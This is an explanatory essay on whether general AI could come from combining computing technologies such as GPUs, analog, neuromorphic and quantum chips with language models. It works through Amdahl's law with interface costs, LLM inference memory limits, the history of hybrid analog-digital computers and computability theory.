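# Combining Computing Technologies as a Route to General AI, and the Part Language Models Could Play

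## The proposal and the background it needs

General AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), means a system that matches people across most kinds of cognitive work. The best-known route towards it is to keep enlarging large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM learns to predict the next piece of a text and is usually trained further to follow instructions, reason and act. Some researchers and policy institutes instead expect general AI to come from several computing technologies working together, including a language model. A suite here means two or more different computing technologies, hardware or software, that work on one task and exchange results.

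Several of the candidates differ in substrate, the physical means by which a machine carries out a computation:

- Accelerators, such as graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units, are digital chips that do a narrow class of operations, chiefly multiplying matrices, faster or with less energy than a general processor.
- Analog in-memory chips hold a network's numbers as electrical properties of a memory array and do the arithmetic right there, by letting currents add up.
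- Optical processors do similar arithmetic with light.
- Neuromorphic chips imitate nervous systems: they usually keep memory next to computation and become active only when an event arrives.
- Quantum processors compute with qubits, whose joint state takes a list of numbers called amplitudes to describe and whose answer comes out through measurement.
- Conventional software, such as databases, search algorithms, simulators and theorem provers, follows explicit procedures on ordinary digital processors.

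These technologies are not equally ready. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, report that GPUs and other digital accelerators are in production today. They consider chips that compute inside memory the most promising near-term addition, and neuromorphic and optical hardware not yet ready for production at the scale of the largest models.

### Who has proposed it

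The idea of combining different kinds of computing hardware predates ChatGPT. In *The Future of Computing*, Gil and Green (2019) of IBM wrote that future machines would run on "bits + neurons + qubits". Classical processors would do exact calculation and storage, neural networks on specialised digital and analog chips would do the learning, and quantum processors would handle problems too hard for classical machines. Cloud software would hide the differences from the user. Their goal was what they called Broad AI, a system that moves between tasks and combines learning with reasoning. They thought general AI was still far off and did not present this combination as a way to achieve it.

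Maykish, Bajraktari and colleagues (2024) wrote *AGI Will Arrive in Three Ways* for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy organisation with roots in the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The November 2024 version describes three routes to AGI. One is scaling, in which LLMs keep improving as developers give them more data, computation and money. In another, particular functions, such as planning, memory, sensing and the coordination of hundreds of specialised models, improve separately and then combine with LLMs and with each other. The third goes through the foundations of AI: computing hardware, microelectronics, data centres, networks and energy.

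Maykish and colleagues argue for a suite of computing technologies in their discussion of computing hardware. Quantum, neuromorphic and reversible computing (which avoids erasing information to save energy) would each bring strengths and weaknesses, alongside classical supercomputers. They write that "a real frontier lies in integrating the advantages of each kind of computing" into one system. They expect the three routes to merge into a fourth. In their sketch of it, users would interact with an LLM or an AI agent supported by better memory, reasoning and learning, while quantum computers did advanced modelling next to classical ones. They think that even if scaling stalled, LLMs would settle at some useful cost and remain the interface between people and "systems-of-systems".

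This is thin evidence. Maykish and colleagues report no measurement of a combined system. They support combining functions with what they call a simple thought experiment, in which one adds the missing abilities to today's AI and asks what results. They are also more careful about quantum computing than their conclusion suggests. They expect it to serve AI as an external source of models of the physical world, and do not consider it a driver of AI innovation in itself.

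RAND, a US policy research organisation, published *Charting Multiple Courses to Artificial General Intelligence* in April 2025. According to *A World with Smart AI but Not Human-Level AI* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, RAND's researchers doubted that ever larger language models (LLMs) would be enough and recommended a portfolio of alternatives, from neural networks with physics built in to brain-inspired computing. A portfolio need not combine the technologies in it. For example, a government could fund brain-inspired chips in case LLMs disappoint, without ever connecting the two. AEI's article says the alternatives would "supplement LLMs", which could mean combining them with LLMs or developing them separately.

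Other versions of the idea need no unusual hardware. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) suggests that a society of specialist models could offer many of the useful properties of general AI without one all-knowing model. The society would have to cover enough domains, resolve conflicts among the specialists and transfer structured information between them, which are demanding conditions. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) also includes a "system of systems" route in its survey. A more specific conjecture is that the ingredients are about five kinds of neural-network block, a few dozen classical algorithms to direct them, and a dozen or so tools such as a physics simulator, an algebra engine and a theorem prover. These counts are guesses, but they give builders something to try.

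Some who favour a mixture don't want an LLM at its centre. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), which presents a software framework for general AI, argues that simple architectures such as current LLMs "or anything centered on these" will not achieve it. That objection would apply to a suite in which the LLM draws up the plan and picks the tools, but it might not apply to one in which the LLM only relays messages between the user and other systems.

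### A weak reading and a strong one

The claim that general AI will come from a suite of computing technologies can be read in two ways. The weak reading is that a suite speeds up AI that engineers already know how to build, or lowers its cost. The strong reading is that a suite can do things that none of its parts can do alone. Evidence for the weak reading is often easy to find, but it gives little support to the strong one.

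The examples in Gil and Green's paper illustrate the difference. Their example of "bits + neurons" is Summit, a supercomputer with more than 9,000 conventional processors and more than 27,000 GPUs, on which researchers cut the training time of a video-recognition model from 50 hours to 14 minutes. Accuracy stayed level, at 74.1% before and 74.0% after, so the only gain was in speed. The roughly 200-fold speed-up came from using 256 nodes instead of one, and each node had the same mix of processors, so the result doesn't show that mixing them helped.

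Their case of "qubits + neurons" looks more like the strong claim. A two-qubit processor sorted data points into two classes with nearly 100% success by mapping them into a quantum state space where the classes separate. The hope is that larger versions will use mappings that classical machines cannot compute efficiently. But the researchers had constructed the data to be separable by the mapping used in the experiment, and any laptop can track the four amplitudes that describe the state of two qubits. The experiment thus demonstrated a method; showing a new ability would require a task on which the suite beats its best single part for the same budget.

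The two readings overlap in one case. Maykish and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 model became more accurate when it had more processing time to reason, so a suite that lowers the price of computation could make possible a task that nobody could previously afford. Even then, the ability belongs to the model, and the suite only makes it affordable. Two claims in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which concerns AI beyond the human level, need similar care. The first is that progress along several pathways at once could compound. A better algorithm on a cheaper chip would do that, but it would still be a weak gain. The second is that collectives of AI systems may become much more intelligent than their members. That is a strong claim, but such a collective could consist of copies of one model on identical chips, in which case it would not support mixing technologies.

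How much the strong reading matters depends on whether scaling alone can produce general AI, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) identifies as arguably the central disagreement among forecasters. If larger models are enough, a suite is a way to save money. In RAND's *What to Expect from AI in 2026* (2026), William Marcellino calls current LLMs "powerful but brittle" and expects larger models to hit a limit. If he is right, something else has to supply the missing abilities, and a suite is one candidate. The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because the scaling optimists in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* already assume that the model can use tools and retrieve documents, and a language model joined to a search engine is a suite. A model running on a GPU with an ordinary processor feeding it is strictly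 a suite too. Suites are therefore already common, and the open question is what combining technologies adds.

### What would count as general AI

Mitchell (2024) observes in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* that AI researchers hotly debate what the term means and whether it has any coherent meaning, while companies and governments base large decisions on it. Some definitions are at least specific enough to test.

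A common definition of general AI requires a system to match or exceed people at most economically useful cognitive work. A tester could list the tasks that make up a broad range of occupations, give them to both the system and working professionals, and count the tasks on which the system does at least as well. The tester must still decide how skilled the professionals should be, and whether "most" refers to tasks, jobs or wages.

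The other is financial. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, drawing on reporting by TechCrunch, describes an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which general AI arrives when AI can create $100 billion in profits. Accountants could more or less determine whether AI had met that threshold, but it is a poor measure of generality. It also blurs the line between the weak and strong readings, because a suite that halved the cost of running today's models would bring a company closer to $100 billion without adding any abilities. The work-based test is harder to pass in this way, because cheaper computation helps only if it improves performance on the tasks.

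Both thresholds are far below superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* requires a superintelligent system to outperform groups of thousands of human experts who work together for years.

### How a language model runs

Whether other hardware can help an LLM depends on what the LLM does when someone types a question. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has up to 96 layers, according to *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). What happens in a layer depends on the weights, billions of numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while the model is in use. Most current LLMs are transformers, in which two kinds of layer alternate.

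An attention layer mixes information between tokens. In the sentence "Anna paid the driver and thanked him", it lets the token "him" take in information from "driver". For every token the model computes three new lists, a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the current token with the keys of the tokens up to that point, turns the resulting scores into shares that add up to one, and sums the values in those shares. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and with d for the length of a key, the operation is

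softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where softmax is the function that turns scores into shares. A text of n tokens gives rise to a table of n × n scores, so the work of attention over a whole text grows with the square of its length.

A feed-forward layer transforms each token separately. According to Patel and Singh, these layers account for about two thirds of a typical model's parameters and arithmetic. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one.

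Running the model has two phases. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt in parallel. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. To avoid recomputing the keys and values of those earlier tokens, the system stores them in the KV cache, which attention reads again for every new token. In the usual 16-bit format the cache takes

2 × L × h × d × n × 2 bytes

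for L layers, h key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values within a layer), keys of length d and n tokens. The first 2 is there because the cache holds both keys and values, the last because a 16-bit number takes two bytes. For LLaMA-3 8B, a small open model from Meta with 16 GB of weights, the figures in Patel and Singh's survey work out at about 131 kilobytes per token. A text of 4,000 tokens needs about half a gigabyte and one of 128,000 tokens needs 17.2 GB, more than the weights themselves. (Some models of this generation cannot take so long a text, but the arithmetic shows the trend.) The older LLaMA-2 7B, which does not share its keys and values among groups of heads, would need 68.7 GB.

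Moving all these numbers often takes more energy than the arithmetic. Patel and Singh report that fetching 64 bits from memory outside the chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while a floating-point operation on them takes a few picojoules. These figures are for chips well over a decade old, so the ratio matters more than the exact values. Memory has also fallen behind in speed. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the 64-bit arithmetic rate of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while the rate at which they could read memory rose only 17-fold.

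Prefill handles this well because one read of a weight serves every token of the prompt. Decode for a single user reads all the weights to produce one token, then reads them all again for the next. Five memory stacks of the kind that Ma and Patterson list for Nvidia's H100 deliver at most about 4,100 GB per second, so reading the 16 GB of LLaMA-3 8B takes roughly 4 milliseconds. That limits output to about 250 tokens per second, however fast the chip can multiply. If decode must also read a full 128,000-token cache, the limit falls to about 120. Under the roofline model, a chip's operations per second cannot exceed either its peak arithmetic rate or its memory bandwidth times the operations it performs per byte read. *FengHuang* (2025) reports that Qwen3 moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation in decode as in prefill.

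The rule has exceptions. When a server handles many users together, one read of the weights serves all of them, and *SPAD* (2025) shows through modelling that arithmetic can become the limit in decode when batches are large enough. Batching doesn't reduce reads of the cache, because each conversation has its own. In the same modelling, very short and very long prompts push prefill towards the memory limit.

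Attaching a device that multiplies faster to an LLM will do little for decode if the same data must still be read from memory. The weights don't change during use, so they could sit in memory that is slow or difficult to rewrite. The KV cache could not, because it grows with every token. Ma and Patterson would therefore put the weights in a proposed high-bandwidth form of flash memory, which wears out with rewriting, and keep the cache in ordinary memory.

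## When technologies complement each other

Decode is one case of a general problem. A new device helps only with the share of the work it takes over, and handing over that work adds overhead. Whether two technologies are worth combining therefore depends on the task and the connection between them as much as on the devices.

### Complements, substitutes and spares

Take a task and a budget, in money, energy or time. Let P(A) be the best performance that anyone can get by spending the whole budget on technology A, and P(B) the same for technology B. Let P(A+B) be the best performance from dividing the budget between A, B and whatever connects them. The two are complementary, for that task and budget, if

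P(A+B) > max(P(A), P(B))

A fair test compares a suite of A and B with a larger A built on the same budget, because the suite will usually beat the original A, if only because it contains A and something more. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, made this comparison for two processors that share a memory. He estimated that the pair needed about 2.2 times the hardware of one processor and delivered about 1.8 times the performance. At the prices of the day, a single processor with twice the hardware would have been four times as fast. That price pattern no longer holds, but the example shows how a pair can look like a success when it is compared only with one of its halves.

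Two technologies are substitutes if either can do the job and a mixture does no better than the better one alone. Two brands of chip are substitutes, for example, if they run the same LLM at a similar cost per token. A redundant part, such as a spare server, does nothing until another part fails. It adds reliability, which may well be worth the money, but not speed or ability. A quantum processor and a GPU cluster that sit side by side but serve different customers do not form a suite, because they exchange no results.

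### Amdahl's law with an interface cost

Suppose a job takes one unit of time on the original machine. A share f of that time goes to work that a second device can do s times faster, so this work now takes f/s. The remaining 1 − f stays where it was. Moving data out and back, converting it and waiting for the device add an interface cost c, measured in the same unit. If the two devices take turns, the new time is

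T = (1 − f) + f/s + c

and the speed-up is 1/T. Without c this is Amdahl's law. Amdahl's own paper contains no equations. He argued from instruction counts: about 40% of the instructions that computers executed were "housekeeping" for data, which had to run in sequence. Engineers might halve that share but would hardly cut it to a third, so no amount of parallel hardware could raise throughput more than five to seven times.

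With f = 0.6, the formula gives these results:

| Device speed-up s | Interface cost c | New time T | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.406 | 2.46 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.456 | 2.19 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.506 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.501 | 2.00 |
| unlimited | 0.1 | 0.500 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 1.006 | 0.99 |

Suppose a device takes over a fraction f of a job's original running time and does that part s times faster, while the interface adds an overhead c, also measured as a fraction of the original time. If f is 0.6 and s is 100, the whole job runs about twice as fast when c is 0.1, but slightly slower than before when c is 0.6. An infinitely fast device would barely change either result, and halving the overhead from 0.1 to 0.05 would help more. In general, combining the two technologies saves time only if c < f(1 − 1/s), and the speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − f + c).

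These limits matter in practice. In *Accelerometer*, Sriraman and Dhanotia (2020) profiled seven services on Facebook's production servers. The four that ran machine learning used 42% to 67% of their processor cycles for supporting work such as compression, logging and moving data in and out. Infinitely fast machine learning would have sped up those four services by a factor of only 1.49 to 2.38. The services ranked posts and advertisements with fairly small networks. An LLM would take up a much larger share of a server's time, so f is more favourable today.

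Sriraman and Dhanotia also break c down into set-up time, transfer time and time spent in the queue, summed over all hand-overs and divided by the original running time. Their model came within 3.7% of the measured speed-up in three production cases: an encryption instruction inside the processor, a separate encryption device, and a remote server for machine learning. The delay per hand-over is typically nanoseconds inside a chip, microseconds to a separate device such as a GPU, and milliseconds across an ordinary network. Small jobs should therefore stay on the host processor. If the host needs one nanosecond per byte and a hand-over takes 10 microseconds, a device that is a hundred times faster saves time only on jobs above roughly 10 kilobytes.

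A designer also can't always raise s without changing c. *Optimizing Offload Performance in Heterogeneous MPSoCs* (2024) describes an accelerator built from clusters of cores, which the host had to notify one at a time. Each added cluster increased the overhead and reduced every cluster's share of the work, so beyond four clusters the overhead began to dominate. Once the hardware could notify all clusters at once, the overhead stayed constant.

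The same formula works for energy if 1 stands for the energy of the original job, though the values of f, s and c will differ. Shoaib Bin Altaf and Wood (2015), in *LogCA*, note that the overhead of a hand-over can cancel the gain in energy efficiency as well as in speed. A host that does other useful work while the accelerator runs can hide some of the delay, but every conversion and transfer still uses energy.

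### How to tell whether a suite adds an ability

The formula cannot measure a gain in ability, because it assumes the same job with the same result before and after. Measuring that gain requires testing on tasks. Let S(A) be the set of tasks that A solves within the budget, at some agreed success rate, and define S(B) and S(A+B) likewise. The gain in ability is the set of tasks in S(A+B) that are in neither S(A) nor S(B).

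A suite can pass this test just by providing an existing ability on a smaller budget, so the tester should repeat the comparison with larger budgets for the single parts. If the gap closes at two or ten times the original budget, the suite only reduced the budget needed. A gap that remains at every realistic budget supports the strong reading.

What counts as a task also matters. Imagine software that sends chess positions to a chess engine and requests for letters to an LLM. It solves all the tasks that either part can solve but no others, so it shows no gain on this test, even though it is broader than both. But writing a chess column with sound analysis and readable prose may be beyond either part alone. Since general AI is a matter of breadth, counting whole jobs like this is probably closer to what people care about. It also makes gains much easier to find, so a claimed gain means little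 unless we know what counted as a task.

### Cognitive synergy

Ben Goertzel of the OpenCog Foundation proposed "cognitive synergy", the main attempt to define gains of this kind within a theory of general intelligence. He argues that a general intelligence needs different methods of creating knowledge for different kinds of memory, such as memory of facts, skills and perceptions. In his view, each method runs into its own combinatorial explosion, where possibilities multiply too fast to search, and needs the other methods to overcome it.

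Goertzel (2017), in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, starts from a definition of being stuck. A process looks for some pattern P that it could bring about and that would serve the system's goals. Its degree of stuckness is

stuck = 1 − max over P of (g × u × e × v)

Here g is how strongly P is associated with achieving the goals in the near future, and e is the estimated probability that the process can bring about P with the resources it has. The factors u and v are the confidence in those two estimates. Two processes have synergy if, in many situations, exactly one of them is stuck.

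Goertzel's example has a system that knows that Bob is nice and needs to work out whether Bob is helpful. Logical inference might get there directly, at great expense. It might be cheaper to translate the problem into the terms of evolutionary learning, which improves candidate programs by variation and selection, solve it there, and translate the answer back. For processes A and B he conjectures that often

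cost(A to B) + cost(B's work) + cost(B to A) ≪ cost(A's work)

If A would use 1 unit of resources on its own, this inequality becomes c + 1/s ≪ 1, which is Amdahl's law for the case f = 1 with interface overhead added. The inequality therefore describes a saving in resources, and it implies a gain in ability only where A's direct route would need more resources than anyone has.

A related conjecture is that two processes work best together when they are similar enough to easily translate and use each other's half-finished work, but different enough that they don't get stuck on the same problems. This is a sensible guess, and it applies just as well to an LLM and a theorem prover.

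The idea is still a guess. Goertzel offers three conjectures but no theorems or experiments, and he calls his application of it to his own AI design "somewhat 'hand-wavy'". *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), which restates the idea, still presents the central inequality as a proposal.

The model assumes that the processes share one memory and can read each other's partial results, which may not be true of processes on separate machines. It also relies on each process's own estimate of its prospects, so a process that is wrong but rates its prospects highly doesn't count as stuck and gets no help. The definition also allows pairs in which one process contributes nothing. If A never gets stuck and B always does, exactly one of them is stuck in every situation, so the pair counts as synergetic. A better definition would require each process to help the other when it is stuck,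 at least some of the time, which is close to the test on tasks above. Goertzel's processes are algorithms that could all run on one ordinary computer, so even a proof of his conjectures would support combining methods without settling whether to combine hardware.

### A pairing that lasted: the CPU and the GPU

The ordinary processor, or CPU, runs the operating system, manages the network and disks, and copes well with programs that branch unpredictably. The GPU does large, regular calculations. Research cited in *Taming Offload Overheads in a Massively Parallel Open-Source RISC-V MPSoC* (2025) found that the benefit of moving an application to a GPU depends largely on the problem's size and its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte of data. Both follow from the formula. A large problem spreads the set-up overhead over more work, and high intensity means that little data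 has to move for each operation the GPU performs.

An LLM that fits in the GPU's memory suits this arrangement. Its weights cross the link once, and after that the traffic is mostly tokens, so f is close to 1 and c is small. If the whole budget went to CPUs, the model would run much more slowly. If it all went to GPUs, there would be no host to load the model or pass on the user's question. The CPU and GPU are therefore complementary by the definition above.

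A CPU and a GPU don't pass the stricter test of ability. Given enough time, a CPU with enough memory can carry out any calculation that a GPU can, so the only tasks that require both are those with a deadline or a tight budget.

The pairing also lasted because the CPU did not catch up. Sriraman and Dhanotia describe diminishing returns from successive generations of servers since Dennard scaling ended and smaller transistors stopped needing proportionally less power. Hybrid analog-digital computers, by contrast, competed with a technology that was improving much faster.

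### A pairing that faded: the hybrid computer

An analog computer of the 1960s solved an equation with a circuit whose voltages followed the same equation. For dx/dt = −λx, the equation of decay, an engineer fed the output of an integrator back to its input through a multiplier set to λ, and the voltage then fell just as x would. All the circuit's elements worked at once, whereas a digital computer had to calculate x in many small steps. But the digital computer was more precise and much better at logic and storage.

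According to the Computer History Museum's *The Best of Both Worlds*, companies built hybrid computers in the 1950s by coupling digital machines with analog ones for missile-guidance simulations, and most analog manufacturers sold hybrids by the 1960s. The analog side generally calculated quantities that changed over time, and the digital side made logical decisions based on them. Converters turned voltages into numbers and back. Tsividis's *Not Your Father's Analog Computer* recounts that NASA used analog and hybrid computers for simulations in the Apollo programme and its predecessors, and in some cases for flight control.

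For a while, informed buyers preferred hybrid computers. When Lockheed needed to upgrade its hybrid machines in 1966, IBM proposed an all-digital system, but Lockheed chose a large digital computer with four large analog ones, according to the Computer History Museum's *Hybrid Computing at Lockheed*. In 1970, Rubin's *Analog/hybrid* estimated that nearly half of the larger analog consoles then on sale were going into hybrid systems. Rubin worked for Electronic Associates, the leading manufacturer, so he had a commercial interest in an optimistic estimate.

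That makes Rubin's account of the weaknesses more telling. Some early analog machines could solve a complex set of equations in 5 milliseconds, but the user then waited days for someone to rewire them for the next problem. By 1970 set-up could in theory take seconds, but Rubin estimated that a large digital computer would need two to five hours to analyze the output from one hour of hybrid running. The analog part had made f/s tiny without speeding up the rest of the job. Rubin also wrote that many small studies suited to analog machines had gone to the digital computer "simply because it was available", while single high-priority projects tied up the analog consoles.

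*The role of hybrid computers in simulation and control* (1971) credits the minicomputer with making hybrid computers practical by supplying a low-cost digital half, but warns that the same machine might soon make an all-digital alternative cheaper.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a simulation takes 1 unit of time on a digital computer, with 90% of it spent on differential equations that an analog machine solves a thousand times faster. If set-up and conversion add 0.1, the hybrid takes 0.1 + 0.0009 + 0.1, or about 0.2, and is five times as fast. Now suppose digital computers become ten times faster at the same price. The all-digital run takes 0.1. The hybrid's digital share falls to 0.01, but if set-up and conversion still take 0.1, its total is about 0.11, so it is now slower than the all-digital run even though it has also sped up.

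Historians give different reasons for the decline of hybrid analog-digital computers. The Computer History Museum points to faster digital machines and to simulation languages, which let programmers do in software what they had done with circuits. Tsividis blames the limits of 1970s technology, which made analog machines too hard to work with. These explanations are compatible, but they suggest different prospects for a revival. Better chips could make analog machines easier to work with, but they would also improve the digital machines that compete with them.

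Hybrids probably did offer something close to a gain in ability in their day, but the gain came from speed. Rubin mentions high-frequency problems that overwhelmed large digital computers, and a simulator connected to real equipment has to keep up with that equipment. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* that analog and digital machines can compute the same functions if the analog ones must tolerate small disturbances. Fast enough digital computers could therefore do the hybrids' work, and they eventually took it over.

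Ulmann and colleagues, several of whom work for the analog-computer company anabrid, see a new opening for hybrid computers because digital clock speeds have hardly risen in two decades. That does weaken one of the forces that ended the first hybrids. But digital chips have kept improving in other ways, mainly by doing more operations in parallel, so a new hybrid would again have to outpace them.

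## What different hardware can and cannot add

Perhaps all new hardware is like the hybrid computers, in that it can make a computation faster or cheaper but can't give a machine an ability that an ordinary computer lacks. The theory of computation mostly supports this view, but it doesn't account for deadlines and budgets, which matter a great deal in practice.

### What a machine can compute at all

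In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape, following a finite table of rules. According to the Church–Turing thesis, such a machine can carry out any calculation that a person could do by a mechanical, step-by-step method. A laptop with unlimited time and memory could do the same. Neither can solve some problems, such as determining, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop.

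*A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) warns that people often misread the Church–Turing thesis, which concerns methods in logic and mathematics, as a claim about machines. A separate claim, the physical Church–Turing thesis, is that no physical device can compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. The physical thesis is the one that matters for a suite of computing technologies because, if it is true, even the most exotic chip computes only functions that an ordinary computer could compute, given enough time and memory.

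"Enough" time might be longer than the age of the universe, so theorists also study efficiency. They call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. For an input of size 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps would run for about 40,000 years, even at a billion billion steps per second. According to the extended Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can efficiently compute anything that any reasonable machine can compute efficiently. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) gives a version for analog machines that goes back to Vergis and colleagues in 1986. Under this version, a digital computer can simulate any finite analog computer in time at most polynomial in the resources the analog computer uses.

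These definitions ignore constant factors. A chip that ran every program a million times faster would contradict none of the theses, so even if they are all true, an engineer can learn little from them about which chip to buy.

### Analog machines and unlimited precision

Analog machines look like good candidates for exceeding Turing's, because they work with continuous quantities. The computer scientist Olivier Bournez examines this possibility in his part of the November 2026 paper by Ulmann and colleagues. He starts from a model that Claude Shannon proposed in 1941, in which constants, adders, multipliers and integrators are the only components. The signals that such a machine can generate are exactly the solutions of equations of the form

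y′ = p(y)

where y is a list of changing quantities and p a list of polynomials. The decay circuit described earlier is the simplest case, with p(x) = −λx.

If the analog machine must output f(t) at time t, it cannot produce some ordinary functions, such as the Gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. It can compute the Gamma function under the usual, looser definition of "compute", in which the user sets the input as a starting value and reads off an output that gets closer to the answer the longer the machine runs. Under this definition, the machine can compute a real function on a closed, bounded interval if and only if a Turing machine can compute it to any desired accuracy.

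Claims that analog machines can compute more than Turing machines rely on unlimited precision. Suppose the hundredth binary digit of some voltage recorded whether the hundredth computer program ever stops, and so on for every digit and program. A device that could read this voltage exactly would solve a problem that no Turing machine can solve. But nobody can set or read a voltage to infinitely many digits, and any noise wipes out all the digits beyond some point. This is why the equivalence mentioned earlier has a condition, that analog machines compute exactly what Turing machines do if they must tolerate small disturbances. Unpredictable physical processes don't help either. *Computing over the Reals* points out that a fair coin toss cannot be used to compute hard functions, because it isn't robust.

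Speed is harder to compare, because an engineer can make an analog circuit run faster just by changing the time constant of its integrators. Running time is therefore a poor measure of how much work a problem takes. Bournez instead uses the length of the solution curve, which is the total distance that the quantities in y travel. For example, a point that goes round a circle of radius 1 a million times covers 2π million units, whether each lap takes a second or a microsecond. A circuit could also speed itself up as it runs, but the signal driving the acceleration would have to grow, and that growth would add to the length.

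When effort is measured this way, the equivalence extends to efficiency. *Polynomial Time Corresponds to Solutions of Polynomial Ordinary Differential Equations* (2016) proved that the problems a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time are those that polynomial differential equations can solve with curves of polynomial length. Later work linked a Turing machine's memory to the precision the analog quantities need. Anyone who claims that an analog machine is fundamentally faster would therefore have to show a short curve that doesn't need extreme precision. The theorem covers an idealised family of machines, not every physical process, but that family is close to what analog engineers build.

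### Why quantum computers may be an exception

Quantum computers don't contradict the basic thesis, because a conventional computer can simulate them. It can store the state of n qubits as a list of 2ⁿ amplitudes and update the list after every operation. The list holds about a billion numbers for 30 qubits, and for 300 it would hold more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. This kind of simulation is possible in principle but quickly becomes impractical as qubits are added, and most researchers believe that for some problems no efficient conventional method exists. If they are right, the extended thesis is false.

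Their best-known evidence is factoring, or splitting a large number into primes. A quantum computer could do this in time polynomial in the number of digits, while the known classical methods take far longer. But nobody has proved that a fast classical method is impossible, and in November 2026 rumours spread that an AI laboratory had found one. Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had mentioned the rumours on his blog, later added that he was nearly sure only of something much weaker than fast factoring. Anthropic then published findings about a different family of encryption methods. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) reports that reviewers found no practical break of the standards in use.

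Quantum hardware can't yet settle whether the extended thesis holds either. Hackaday's *Why Haven’t Quantum Computers Factored 21 Yet?* reports that, as of February 2026, no quantum computer had factored even 21 without shortcuts. If the thesis fails, it fails only for certain problems. In Hindustan Times' *Quantum computers promise mathematical superpowers*, Aaronson estimates that a quantum computer offers no advantage for 90% of tasks.

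### The same weights on two machines

An ideal analog chip running LLaMA-3 8B, the small open model discussed earlier, would hold the same eight billion weights as a GPU running it, compute the same layers and make errors no larger than the GPU's rounding errors. For any prompt, the two machines would assign practically the same probabilities to the next token. Their texts could still diverge when two words are nearly tied and a small error decides between them, but this can also happen between two GPUs and gives neither machine an advantage. On any exam without a time limit, both would get the same score on average, and they would invent the same kinds of false facts.

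Changing the hardware adds no ability as long as the weights and the calculation stay the same, so an optical chip that computed the same function would do no better. If a model behaves differently on a real analog chip, it is more likely to perform worse than better. Ulmann and colleagues explain that memory devices vary and engineers can't program them perfectly, so the weights on the chip differ from the intended ones and accuracy falls.

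One reasonable objection to this experiment is that it takes the weights as given, when hardware also influences which models people build. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) recounts the argument that today's networks won a "hardware lottery" because their training methods happened to suit the available parallel chips. Different chips might have led researchers to different networks, perhaps with abilities that LLMs lack. A GPU could still run those networks, though less efficiently, but researchers who had only GPUs might never have found them. This is probably the best argument for expecting new abilities from new hardware, but it is hard to test until someone has built both the hardware and the network.

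### When a cost becomes a limit

For one user with a short prompt, memory bandwidth limits the GPU to about 250 tokens per second. The ideal chip would produce about 25,000 if it were a hundred times faster. Nobody would notice the difference in conversation, because people speak about 200 words per minute, which is fewer than 7 tokens per second at Olin-Ammentorp's rate of two tokens per word.

But a robot might have to generate 100 tokens of reasoning before it reaches for a falling glass. A glass that slips off a table 75 centimetres high hits the floor after about 0.4 seconds. The GPU would need all of that time to generate the tokens, while the chip would need only 4 milliseconds, leaving almost the whole fall for moving the arm.

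Buying more GPUs might not close this gap. Engineers can split a model across several GPUs so that each reads only some of the weights, but the GPUs then have to exchange results within every layer, and the model still has to produce tokens one at a time. Each added GPU therefore helps less. If no affordable number of GPUs were fast enough to catch the glass, the chip would count as a gain in ability under the earlier test, even though it computes nothing that a GPU could not.

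Energy can have the same effect. A 100-watt-hour battery lasts 12 minutes at 500 watts and 20 hours at 5 watts, which could make the difference between a demonstration and a useful robot. The saving matters much less if the robot has a good radio link to a data centre, because the battery then doesn't have to power the model.

A more efficient machine lets people do something new when it can stay within an outside limit, such as time or money, that other machines would exceed. The time a body takes to fall is fixed, but the amount of computing a given budget buys grows each year. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold per year, so a task costing $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. At that rate, digital competitors would match a chip with a hundredfold cost advantage in a little over three years. This understates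 the chip's lead, because much of the fall comes from better algorithms, which might also run on the chip. The paper estimates that hardware alone improves by a factor of about 1.5 per year. At that rate the lead would last about 11 years, during which some people could do things that others could not afford.

Suppose the analog chip learns by adjusting its weights as it works, while the GPU keeps its weights fixed. After a month in the same office, the chip's weights would hold information about the staff and their habits, so the two machines would answer the same question differently. That difference comes from the rule that changes the weights, not from the hardware. A GPU that applied the same rule to the same experience would end up with the same weights, although the hardware would determine how much time and energy the learning took.

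It could greatly reduce that cost. Networks are usually trained by sending error signals backwards through all their layers, which is difficult in analog circuits. Ulmann and colleagues describe an alternative called equilibrium propagation. The circuit first settles into a state of minimum energy with its outputs free. Then a weak signal nudges the outputs towards the right answer, and the circuit settles again. Each weight changes according to the difference between the two voltage readings across its own device, so no error signal has to travel through the network. An inexpensive chip of this type could keep learning where retraining on a GPU would be too slow or expensive.

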